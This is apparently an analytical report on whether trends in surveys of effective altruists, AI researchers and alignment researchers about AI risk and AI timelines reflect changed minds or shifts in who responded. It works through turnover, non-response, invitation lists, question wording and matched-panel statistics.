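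The share of respondents who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority rose by at least 21 points. A 13-point shift in the share who were highly engaged could explain at most 13 of those points, even if every highly engaged respondent gave AI risk that rating and nobody else did. Support must therefore have grown among highly engaged respondents, the rest, or both. If support differed by 30 points between the two groups, which is more realistic, the shift would account for about 4 points of the rise.

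Other measured changes in the sample have probably lowered ratings of AI risk. Elsey and Moss found that older respondents gave longtermist causes lower ratings, and that men favoured them more strongly over neartermist ones. Sleegers and Moss report that the typical respondent's age rose from 25 in 2014 to 29 in 2022, and that the share of men fell from 70.5% in 2020 to 66.2% in 2022. Adjusting for age and gender might therefore make the unexplained rise slightly larger.

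Geography could have added only a little to the rise. If the Bay Area's share of respondents had tripled from its 2017 level and the gap in support between the Bay Area and elsewhere had stayed the same, overall support for AI would have risen by 1.3 points.

### What standardisation can miss

Standardisation adjusts only for traits that the survey measures, and those traits predict people's views poorly. Dullaghan's 2019 models used group membership, diet, politics, gender and other characteristics to predict ratings, and explained only 2% to 11% of the variation. People who share these traits still disagree widely about AI, so turnover could replace sceptics with enthusiasts without changing the sample's measured traits.

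For example, suppose a survey has 500 highly engaged respondents. A hundred who rate AI risk 3 leave, and a hundred equally engaged newcomers who rate it 5 join. The group's average rises by 0.4 points even though nobody has changed their mind. So a rise within both engagement groups rules out a change in the engagement mix as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out turnover.

To make an adjustment like the one in the Xbox study, analysts would need to know which cause each respondent supported in an earlier wave, but most people's answers aren't linked across waves.

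Adjusting for engagement can also remove real changes of mind, because engagement, unlike year of birth, can change along with a person's beliefs. Someone who joins a local group, goes to conferences and reads about AI may become more engaged and more worried about AI as part of the same process.

Suppose the same 1,000 people answer both surveys. At first, 440 are highly engaged and rate AI risk 3.7 on average, while the other 560 rate it 3.2. Over the next three years, 110 of the less engaged become highly engaged, and their average rating rises from 3.2 to 3.7. Nobody else changes. The overall average rises by 0.055 points, all because those 110 people changed their minds. But the averages for the highly engaged and less engaged groups stay the same, so standardisation attributes the entire rise to the change in the mix of engagement levels.

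Views about AI may also affect engagement. Someone who thinks EA has become too focused on AI may stop going to events and describe themselves as less engaged, without changing their opinion of AI. Another reader of Elsey and Moss's report objected that the definition of engagement favours people who work directly on EA causes over those who donate, so equally committed supporters of global health are classed as less engaged. The survey team agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but noted that other indicators show a similar pattern. People who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give a share of their income to effective charities, also lean more towards longtermist causes than other respondents.

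Finally, the engagement question began in 2019, so its answers can't help explain the first four years of the trend, when opposition to spending on AI fell most clearly.

### Who finds the survey?

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the EA Survey as a mixture of convenience sampling, which takes whoever is easy to reach, and snowball sampling, in which respondents pass the survey on. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list and know how likely each was to be picked. If women are half as likely as men to respond, researchers can correct for this by counting each woman's answers twice. They can't do this for the EA Survey because there is no list of effective altruists to draw from.

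A commenter on McCormick's report called it misleading to present significance tests without warning that the sample was far from random. A member of the survey team replied that the team had tried to make clear it was describing people "in our sample", and that a separate methods article covered the issue. The commenter's point also applies to trends, because a significance test can't show that two waves of the survey reached comparable people.

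The mix of channels matters because different channels bring in very different respondents. In 2020, 59% of those who followed a link shared by another respondent were men, compared with 83% of those who came through an email to the previous survey's respondents.

Dullaghan found that members of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had 2.5 times the odds of giving it top priority, after controlling for other measured traits. If 16% of other respondents gave AI risk top priority, that odds ratio implies that about 32% of LessWrong members did. If LessWrong members' share of the sample then rose by ten percentage points because the forum promoted the survey more prominently, the overall figure would rise by 1.6 points. A single recruitment channel would therefore have to grow enormously to produce the trend, though several could shift at once.

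The organisers made the 2022 survey much shorter, and testers finished it in ten minutes or less, according to *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022). They also extended the deadline by a month. Both changes should have made it easier for less committed people to take part, but the share of highly engaged respondents still rose. This suggests either that the community had become more engaged or that less engaged people had become harder to reach.

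Participation then fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024. Suppose 60% of the roughly 3,050 people who rated causes in 2022 had rated AI as a top or near-top priority. If 71% of those supporters had answered again in 2024, but only 45% of the others, support among the remaining 1,850 would have been 70% without anyone joining or changing their mind. These response rates are invented, and the example leaves out the many new people who joined, but a moderate difference in dropout between supporters and others could produce a ten-point rise.

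Such a difference could easily arise even among dedicated members, since informal polls cited by Rethink Priorities suggest that 30% to 50% of people in heavily engaged audiences take the survey. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a separately recruited sample, almost all of them highly engaged, who ranked causes differently from respondents to the 2020 EA Survey. However, they were asked how promising each cause was, not how much of EA's resources it should get.

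For the 2020 wave, Rethink Priorities planned to check how much key results varied by channel, by engagement and by how long people took to respond. Response time matters because late respondents may resemble people who never respond. The same checks would be useful for the AI trend. If the rating of AI risk rose by similar amounts among people who came through the EA Forum, through 80,000 Hours and through emails to past respondents, a changing mix of channels could not be the main cause. But each channel's audience also changes over time, and a survey link records only where someone clicked, not whether they are a longtime member who changed their mind or a newcomer who already held that view.

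## What explains the earlier forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys?

Unlike the EA Survey, ESPAI (AI Impacts' survey of AI authors) has a precise list of invitees. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers drew it from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

Because the list changes with every wave, few people are likely to appear twice. For the 2022 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the eligible authors, because another survey was using the other half. That implies about 4,300 invitations, and 738 people (17%) replied. Even if all 738 had responded again in 2023, they would have made up only 27% of that year's 2,778 respondents. If they were all still eligible and replied at the 2023 rate of 15%, about 110 responded again, or 4% of the total.

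Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken an earlier survey, but they don't report linking anyone's 2022 and 2023 answers. The 2024 results, which might allow such a link, remain unpublished. Apart from a 2019 follow-up of some 2016 respondents, the series compares one group of respondents with another.

Most, and probably nearly all, of the people whose answers produced the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not contribute to the 2060 forecast. How much this matters depends on how much the two groups would have disagreed if surveyed on the same day.

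### A steady date means a shrinking wait

| Wave | Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Wait until the 50% year | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

Respondents give their forecasts in years from the survey, not as calendar dates. Someone who answered "45 years" in both 2016 and 2022 would have moved their date from 2061 to 2067. To keep the date at 2061, they would have had to answer "39 years" in 2022.

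A steady date is roughly what we should expect from people who have seen nothing surprising, because part of the wait has simply gone by. From 2016 to 2022 the wait fell by seven years, of which six had elapsed. From 2022 to 2023 it fell by fourteen years, of which only one had elapsed. (The waves were fourteen months apart, but the organisers count in whole years.)

The move in the 50% date from 2061 to 2060 is too small to mean anything. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. Although the 50% date barely changed, the year with a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029.

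The last column comes from a separate question about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers ought to be close to those for HLMI, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The occupation forecast also moved differently from the HLMI one, shifting 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 97 people answered the occupation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of this movement could be noise.

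Readers rarely hear about the second question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date from at least one of the questions, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. On both questions, forecasts moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, rather than moving steadily earlier since 2016.

### What the headline date averages

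The organisers have a good reason to average people's probabilities rather than their dates. When they asked in 2023 how many years it would take until HLMI was 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years but the mean was about 457,000, because a few people said "never" and the organisers coded that as 100 million years. Probabilities must be between 0% and 100%, so a few extreme answers can't distort their average this much.

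The equation that splits a change in the average into contributions from stayers, leavers and joiners therefore works for the probability of HLMI by any fixed year, such as 2060, but not for the date at which the average curve crosses 50%.

We can't divide the thirteen-year shift into, say, six years due to newcomers and seven due to people changing their minds, because the date when a combined forecast reaches 50% need not be the average of the groups' dates. For example, one group of researchers might give HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2040, rising by one point a year to 80% by 2070. A second group of equal size might give it only 20% by 2070, rising by three points a year to 50% by 2080. The midpoint between the two groups' dates is 2060, but the combined curve reaches 50% in 2070, when the average of 80% and 20% is 50%.

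We can express the shift as a change in probability. According to Adamczewski's figures, the 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points would pass through 56% in 2060. The real curve runs somewhat above that line because it flattens as it rises, so the 2023 forecast for 2060 is about 60%, up from 50% in the 2022 survey.

The thirteen-year shift in the headline date therefore corresponds to a rise of roughly ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2060. The date moved so far because the probability curve is fairly flat in the middle, so a small change in probability moves the date by many years.

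### How different would the newcomers have to be?

If turnover alone caused the ten-point rise, the newcomers' average probability must have been higher than that of the people they replaced by the gap shown here.

| Share of researchers replaced | Gap needed for a 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 points |
| 20% | 50 points |
| 50% | 20 points |
| 75% | 13 points |
| 100% | 10 points |

If half the respondents are new, and those who left thought much the same as those who stayed, the newcomers' forecasts must average 20 points higher than the stayers' for turnover alone to raise the overall average by 10 points. For example, the stayers might put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 50% and the newcomers at 70%, for an average of 60%.

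At least 73% of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022, but that does not by itself support the explanations in the bottom rows of the table. Most of these people were probably working in AI in 2022 too, and had no eligible paper, were in the half that got no invitation, or ignored the email. If both waves are fair samples of the same field, the change in respondents adds only random noise to the comparison.

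Grace and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the shift. They took the respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, trimmed the most extreme answers, and compared the two waves. The average forecast was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). Chance differences in who replied don't explain that gap, and neither do a few extreme answers, since those were trimmed.

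Whether turnover could explain the change depends partly on how many respondents were new to the field. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest. If half the respondents arrived at an even pace over five years, about 10% arrived in any one year and 12% in fourteen months. For turnover at that rate to explain the change, newcomers would have had to give probabilities more than 80 points higher than the people they replaced. If the field was growing fast and the true share was 20%, the gap would still have to be 50 points, with newcomers close to certain of something that the people they replaced thought unlikely. Some respondents had also worked in another area of AI before their main one, which makes the share of true newcomers smaller.

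Turnover is a much more serious possibility over the longer run. About half of the 2023 respondents had not yet started in their main area by 2018, so comparing 2016 with 2023 largely means comparing different people. But the forecast date moved by one year over the six years when so many new researchers arrived, then by thirteen years over fourteen months with far less turnover. Turnover could only explain this if the people who arrived in 2022 and 2023 were very different from all earlier arrivals.

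### Did a different invitation list matter?

The easiest explanation to check is that adding four venues brought in people with different views, even if nobody joined or left the field. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues compared this group with the rest and found that their 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. With a gap that small, the new venues could have moved the headline date by little more than a month. The gap for full automation of labour was 6.3 years, which might account for two or three years of the 48-year shift in that date.

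That comparison rules out the added venues as the explanation. It can't show that the people who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 thought like those who published there in 2021, because both sets of answers come from the 2023 wave.

Where people studied makes more difference. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else, and a gap in the same direction appeared in 2016 and 2022. They made up 39% of those who gave both a region and an HLMI forecast. If their share had grown by 20 percentage points between the waves, a large change for fourteen months, the headline date would have come forward by about two years. Even a change from no Asian-educated respondents to only Asian-educated respondents would account for only about eleven of the thirteen years. These figures are approximate because dates don't average exactly, but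 they show that changes in where respondents studied fall far short of explaining the shift.

The breakdown most relevant to turnover is by time in the field. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in the field and found no significant difference in their HLMI forecasts. But each group had only 36 to 65 people, and individual answers varied widely. For the chance of HLMI within 20 years, for instance, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. A comparison between two such groups therefore has a margin of error of about 12 to 15 points. Grace and colleagues could easily have missed a ten-point gap between newcomers and veterans. For fourteen months of turnover to explain the earlier forecasts, however, the gap would have to be 50 or 80 points, which would have been hard to miss.

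Respondents with more years in their field were slightly less worried about the dangers of AI. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Replacing veterans with newcomers should therefore have made the field look slightly more worried. But between 2022 and 2023 the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or higher fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%.

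### Who chose to reply?

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, which leaves more room for doubt than turnover does. Suppose the field has two equally large camps whose views never change. One gives HLMI by 2060 an 80% chance on average, and the other gives it 20%. In 2022, 17% of each camp reply, so the average is 50%. After ChatGPT comes out, the first camp finds the subject exciting, and 20% of its members reply in 2023, compared with only 10% of the second camp. The overall response rate is 15%, close to the 17% in 2022, but the average has risen to 60%, which matches the whole shift between the actual surveys.

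AI Impacts has argued at length against the charge that worried researchers are more likely to take part. The organisers kept the invitation vague, and few people dropped out after starting. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question on extinction were the least concerned, the median answer would still be 5%.

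The organisers also looked at respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to seek out a survey on them. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was again 5%. In 2023 the organisers looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women, people working in industry and authors with at least 1,000 citations were under-represented among those who replied, but most of these traits had no significant link with views on HLMI.

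This is a good defence of the claim that a typical AI researcher sees at least a 5% risk, but it doesn't address the trend. A bias distorts a trend only if the bias grows or shrinks between waves.

Uneven response rates can bias the forecast date in each survey without affecting the change between surveys. For example, researchers educated in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply to the 2023 survey as the average invited researcher, so they made up about 46% of those invited but 39% of respondents. Correcting for this would make the 2023 forecast a little under a year earlier, at about 2046. If they were equally underrepresented in 2022, the same correction would move that year's forecast by a similar amount and leave the thirteen-year shift roughly unchanged.

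To measure any non-response bias in the change in forecasts, the organisers would need to know how respondents differed from non-respondents in both waves, but they examined non-respondents only in 2023. AI Impacts says it has experimented over the years with details such as how much to pay participants, and different incentives may attract different people. The survey has also become better known, so recipients can more easily guess what a vague invitation is about.

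In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. This probably made little difference to the results on HLMI timing, since about 62% of respondents supplied a usable forecast in both waves. It could have affected the results on risk, because only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about good and bad outcomes. If those who left before that question were less worried than those who answered it, the 2022 risk figures were too high and the later fall was smaller than it appears. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The 2022 share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or higher would drop from 48% to 38% only if no more than about 7% of the missing people held that view.

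The fall in concern counts against the explanation that many more people from the AI safety community answered after ChatGPT. Their replies would have pulled the dates forward, but they should also have raised the risk estimates. Selective replies could still explain both results if the extra respondents were excited about AI but not worried about it.

### Evidence that researchers changed their minds

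Forecasts for particular tasks offer a further clue. If bullish people had taken the place of cautious ones, waits should have shortened across the board. Grace and colleagues ran their test on 32 narrow tasks as well, again among the respondents who gave a number of years. Seven of the tasks had clearly shorter waits in 2023, and five of those seven involve language:

- translating speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films
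- transcribing speech in a noisy room
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- writing a best-selling story

The expected waits for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and driving a truck (which the survey treats as an occupation) hardly changed. This would fit respondents who had spent a year watching chatbots improve and had seen less progress from robots. The evidence is only suggestive, because few people answered about each task, and the other two tasks with shorter waits were running a race with a robot body and reconstructing a video scene from a new angle.

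The best explanation for most of the shift between 2022 and 2023 is that people already in the field changed their minds. Turnover would require an implausible gap between the forecasts of people entering the field and those leaving it, and changes in the venues and regional mix account for too few years. Selective replies could explain the shift only if people with earlier forecasts had doubled their response rate relative to people with later ones, even though the invitation barely hinted at the subject. This would also have had to happen without raising the estimates of risk.

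A ten-point rise in average confidence doesn't show how many researchers changed their minds. Perhaps all of them became ten points more confident, or perhaps one in five found the year's events decisive and became fifty points more confident while the rest didn't change.

Later events don't settle the question either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had still expected too little. The shift towards earlier dates in the 2023 survey therefore seems to have been in the right direction. But a field's forecasts can improve because people with better forecasts join it or because its existing members change their minds.

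The forecasts come from people who publish AI research of every kind, few of whom work on safety. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough ceiling on the share who come from the AI safety community. That is fewer than 290 people, and some of them presumably don't work on safety. The forecasts of AI researchers as a whole could therefore move by thirteen years while those of safety researchers moved by more, by less or not at all.

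## Can separate polls of alignment researchers be read as a trend?

It is tempting to line up the polls of safety researchers by date, even though they are not waves of one survey.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 poll of prominent safety and governance researchers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group with a reputation for pessimism about AI, sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. In early 2024 AE Studio ran its *survey for alignment researchers* as an open call, alongside a sister survey for other effective altruists. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees.

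| Date | Who could answer | Invited | Answered | Risk question | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Researchers at about a dozen organisations, plus some independents | 135 | 75 | Chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including through war or misuse | None | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| May 2021 | Staff at six organisations, plus recent OpenAI leavers | About 117 | 44 | Chance that the future is drastically less valuable than it could have been (a) because humanity did too little technical safety research, (b) because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | None | (a) Median 20%, mean 30%; (b) median 30%, mean 40% |
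| Early 2024 | Alignment researchers who saw a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum | Unknown | About 125 | No probability; statements to agree or disagree with | – | Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years |
| February 2026 | Summit attendees | Not published | 59 who agreed to publication | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

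The 2020 figures for overall risk come from a later forum discussion, because the published summary covers only particular scenarios. Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2033. In that survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

There was also a Summit in 2023, but no survey of its attendees seems to be public. Another invitation-only gathering that year was for people who build the EA movement, and 41 of its 45 invitees answered a survey. On average, they thought 47% of the movement's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI, but the survey had no question about how large the risk was.

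Other recent polls cover related groups. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of the AI experts he surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Nearly every alignment researcher knows that term, so Field plainly surveyed a different population.

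### Did concern triple in nine months?

The median estimate of risk was 10% in the August 2020 poll and 30% in the May 2021 poll, if we use Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Both polls invited people from MIRI and several of the same other organisations, so a reader might conclude that safety researchers had become far more worried, but the two questions differed in scope. The 2020 question also counted catastrophes from war and misuse, so the later figure should have been lower if nobody's views had changed.

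The answer format may explain part of the gap. In 2020 respondents picked a probability from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal. In 2021 respondents typed a number. Bensinger also warned that some respondents had followed the online argument that prompted his poll and knew he put a high probability on disaster.

The invitation list made a larger difference than one might expect. Of the 27 people in 2021 who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. Those five gave an average of 80%, while the other 22 averaged 28%, which makes 37% for the whole group. In 2020 only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. With that share, the 2021 average would have been:

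(1/43) × 80% + (42/43) × 28% = 29%

With fewer MIRI staff, the 14-point gap between this group's average and the 2020 average of 23% would therefore have been about 8 points smaller. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows how much one organisation can affect the average. MIRI staff made up about 15% of those invited, so they were not much more likely to reply than anyone else, and most of the effect came from inviting them.

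### From 2021 to 2026

Whether safety researchers appear to have become more or less worried depends on which poll we start from. The median rose from 10% in August 2020 to 25% in 2026, but if we start from the May 2021 poll, it fell from 30% to 25%.

The apparent fall between 2021 and 2026 can't be read as a measure of changed minds, because the two polls asked different questions. The 2021 question had no deadline, which should raise the answers. The 2026 question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which should also raise the answers. Respondents in 2026 also disagreed about what counted. One did not count a future in which people deliberately hand over to successors who share many of their values, while another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely and not necessarily bad. We can't tell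 which question would have drawn the higher number from the same person on the same day.

The two polls would also have to cover the same population. For the 2021 poll, Bensinger invited people who researched long-term AI topics at particular organisations. The Summit brings together a broader group. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes that year's event as being for professionals who work on existential risks directly or indirectly, for example by making grants. A grantmaker who specialises in pandemics could qualify for the Summit but not for Bensinger's poll.

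The polls can be read as a trend only if similar kinds of people replied each time. About 38% of those invited answered in 2021. There is no response rate for 2026, and respondents that year also had to agree to let the organisers share their answers. People with unusual views might be either less or more willing than others to agree.

Even if all of this held, the comparison would show only net change, because nobody has linked individuals' answers. Linking might still be possible for part of the 2021 group, because Bensinger removed respondents' names before he published the data and so must once have had them. Asking those people his two questions again would tell us more about how individuals changed their minds than polling new groups would.

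Turnover in this field is too high to ignore when comparing polls. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 40% of the alignment researchers in the 2024 sample had been involved for two years or more. The other roughly 60% had arrived since early 2022, after both of the early polls. An open call may attract more newcomers than a list of prominent researchers would, but even half that turnover would leave it very uncertain how much the researchers who stayed had changed their views.

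AGI dates don't show a clearer trend. Researchers who in early 2024 did not expect AGI within five years expected it after early 2029. The median of 2033 in a poll two years later is compatible with forecasts having moved earlier, moved later or stayed the same.

### Who decides who is a researcher?

Alignment research has no licence or professional register, so whoever draws up a poll's invitation list decides who counts as a researcher or a leader. Changes in who gets hired, funded or selected for events then affect who is polled, and therefore the results.

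A list based on employers changes whenever those employers hire, shrink or close. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was on both early lists, closed in 2024, so nobody could send the 2021 poll to the same organisations now. Even at the time, it was unclear exactly who belonged on the list. Bensinger's contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel with 85 members and asked only those who fitted the description to answer. The total of 117 invitees includes a guess at how many of those members fitted it.

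Funding can also determine who counts as an alignment researcher. Berg, who worked on AE Studio's surveys, noted that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year, and said this was the population the team meant to sample. If a large funder starts paying for a new kind of research, the people who do it join that population. If they are less pessimistic than existing researchers, average pessimism falls without anyone becoming more hopeful.

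Attendance at the Summit depends on more personal choices. Labenz and Thomson explain that in 2023 a committee of eight selected some of the roughly 160 attendees, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. The organisers said they might expand the recommendations if the event went well, so a later Summit could draw a different mix of people even if the field stayed the same.

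After the 2026 results came out, one critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, circulated essays by central members of that cluster and then polled the group. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that the group was selected for its views, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the essays. Another critic wanted more leading voices from MIRI, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning. Inviting more people from MIRI and the pause campaign would probably raise the median risk estimate at the next Summit, which would make it look as though leaders had become more alarmed.

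### How much is chance?

Suppose 50 people drawn at random from a large field answer a yes-or-no question, and half say yes. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50, or about 7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 20 points, so a rise from 50% to 65% could easily be due to chance.

In a small field the margins of error are somewhat narrower, because the sample covers much of the population. If Bensinger's 117 invitees were the entire field and his 44 respondents were a random sample of it, the margin for a share near 50% would be 12 percentage points instead of 15.

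Averages of probabilities vary a little less. The 2026 answers had a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 24 points, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. If the 2021 answers were equally spread out, the margin of error for the difference between the two means would be about 9 points. The apparent fall from 40% to 34% would then be within the margin of error even if both surveys had asked the same question.

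Bensinger faced this problem when he tested one of his own predictions. In 2017 he guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. In his poll, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave more than 10% to a similar question. He thought the gap partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017. But the 2017 figure was a guess rather than a measurement, and the margin of error on 19 answers is about 22 points, which puts 80% at the edge of the range consistent with the poll.

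All these margins assume random sampling, which none of the polls used, and they don't account for non-response. Fewer than half of those invited in 2021 replied, so without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the median view of everyone invited could have been anything.

### A newer series with the same problem

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, began an annual forecasting survey at the end of 2024. Its first wave had 421 respondents, far more than any of the polls above. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, who organised it, promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Some well-known researchers shared their forecasts, which may have led their followers to take part.

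The resulting group held strong views. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, seventeen years earlier than in the 2023 survey of AI authors. Much of that gap must come from who answered, and some may come from the question, which covered only cognitive tasks.

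OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The later group generally expected faster progress. This difference may not reflect a change in beliefs, because the two groups were different people and the announcement may have drawn in enthusiasts.

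The o3 announcement almost certainly affected forecasts on one question. Before it, the median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was below 24%. Then o3 scored 24%. Since a best score can't fall, anyone who accepted that result had to forecast at least 24%, and the earlier respondents would surely have raised their answers too. A change in who answered is a more serious alternative explanation for the questions on company revenue or public opinion, which o3 did not settle.

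The second wave closed in January 2026, and its results do not seem to be public as of December 2026. Between the waves, the AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. If readers found the survey through *AI 2027*, their answers alone could make the median date earlier. Some forecasters put their names on a public leaderboard, so the organisers could compare those who took part in both years, but people who enjoy competing in public may not be typical.

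### What one-off polls are good for

A single poll can show how widely views differ on one date. At the 2026 Summit, answers on extinction or disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Citing 25% as what AI safety leaders believe hides how widely their answers varied. Clarke and colleagues likewise found sharp disagreement over how an AI catastrophe would happen. For each of their five scenarios, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more that it would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, while the median was between 10% and 12.5%.

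Readers can also compare answers within a single poll. Summit attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. In the 2024 survey, alignment researchers wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected AGI within five years. Neither finding depends on an earlier poll, though who chose to answer could still have distorted both.

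A poll can ask people directly whether they have changed their minds. In 2020, 69% of respondents recalled lowering their probability for a scenario in which a single hostile AI rapidly takes over the world, compared with their first year in the field. The question asked how likely this scenario was if some AI catastrophe happened, so many may have lowered their answer because other catastrophes came to seem more likely, even if this one seemed no less plausible. They also had to remember what they had believed years earlier.

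## What did studies that matched the same people find?

The evidence that AI researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023 is indirect. Turnover among researchers or differences in who replied could also have produced the shift, but only if their effects were implausibly large. A study that links each person's answers at two dates can measure change directly among the people it links. Three such studies cover effective altruists, AI researchers, and a mixed panel of experts and superforecasters.

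| | Effective altruists | AI researchers | Experts and superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2015 and 2017 | 2016 and 2019 | Summer 2025 and spring 2026 |
| People matched | 184 | 49 | 264 |
| Question | How much of EA's resources AI should get | When HLMI will exist | How large AI's impact will be by 2040 |
| Matched people's answers | 36 began to rate AI a top or near-top cause, 7 stopped | 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076 | Average rose by 0.20 levels (experts) and 0.39 levels (superforecasters) |
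| Separate samples | Share wanting no resources for AI fell from 16% to 6% | 50% date moved from 2058 to 2060 | No comparable series |

### Effective altruists, 2015 to 2017

Hurford and Barnett (2017) used scrambled email addresses to link 184 people's answers from 2015 and 2017. They counted someone as moving towards a cause if that person rated it a top or near-top priority in 2017 but not in 2015, and as moving away if the reverse was true. Towards AI, 36 people (19.57%) moved and 7 (3.8%) moved away, a net gain of 29. For global poverty, 9 moved towards it and 17 moved away, a net loss of 8.

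Some of these moves probably don't reflect a change of view, because a person who hesitates between "significant resources" and "near-top priority" may tick one box in 2015 and the other in 2017. But such wavering should move about as many people up as down. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, checks whether the imbalance between the two directions is too large to be explained by wavering or luck.

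On AI, 141 of the 184 people stayed on the same side of the line. They carry no information about the direction of any shift, so the test leaves them out. If there was no overall shift, each of the other 43 was as likely to have moved towards AI as away from it, as in 43 tosses of a fair coin. With *b* people moving towards the cause and *c* moving away:

**chi-squared = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)**

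A result above 3.84 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. For AI the result is (36 − 7)² / 43, or 19.6. Tossing a fair coin 43 times would give a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 about once in 100,000 attempts. For poverty the result is (9 − 17)² / 26, or 2.5, and 26 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 17 about one time in six. The matched group clearly moved towards AI, but its move away from poverty could be due to chance.

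The conclusions swap if the cutoff is raised to separate "top priority" from all other answers. Hurford and Barnett also report the percentages for this cutoff, and converting them to counts gives the other two rows here.

| Cause and rating | Moved towards | Moved away | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, top or near-top | 36 | 7 | 19.6 |
| AI, top only | 24 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Poverty, top or near-top | 9 | 17 | 2.5 |
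| Poverty, top only | 11 | 35 | 12.5 |

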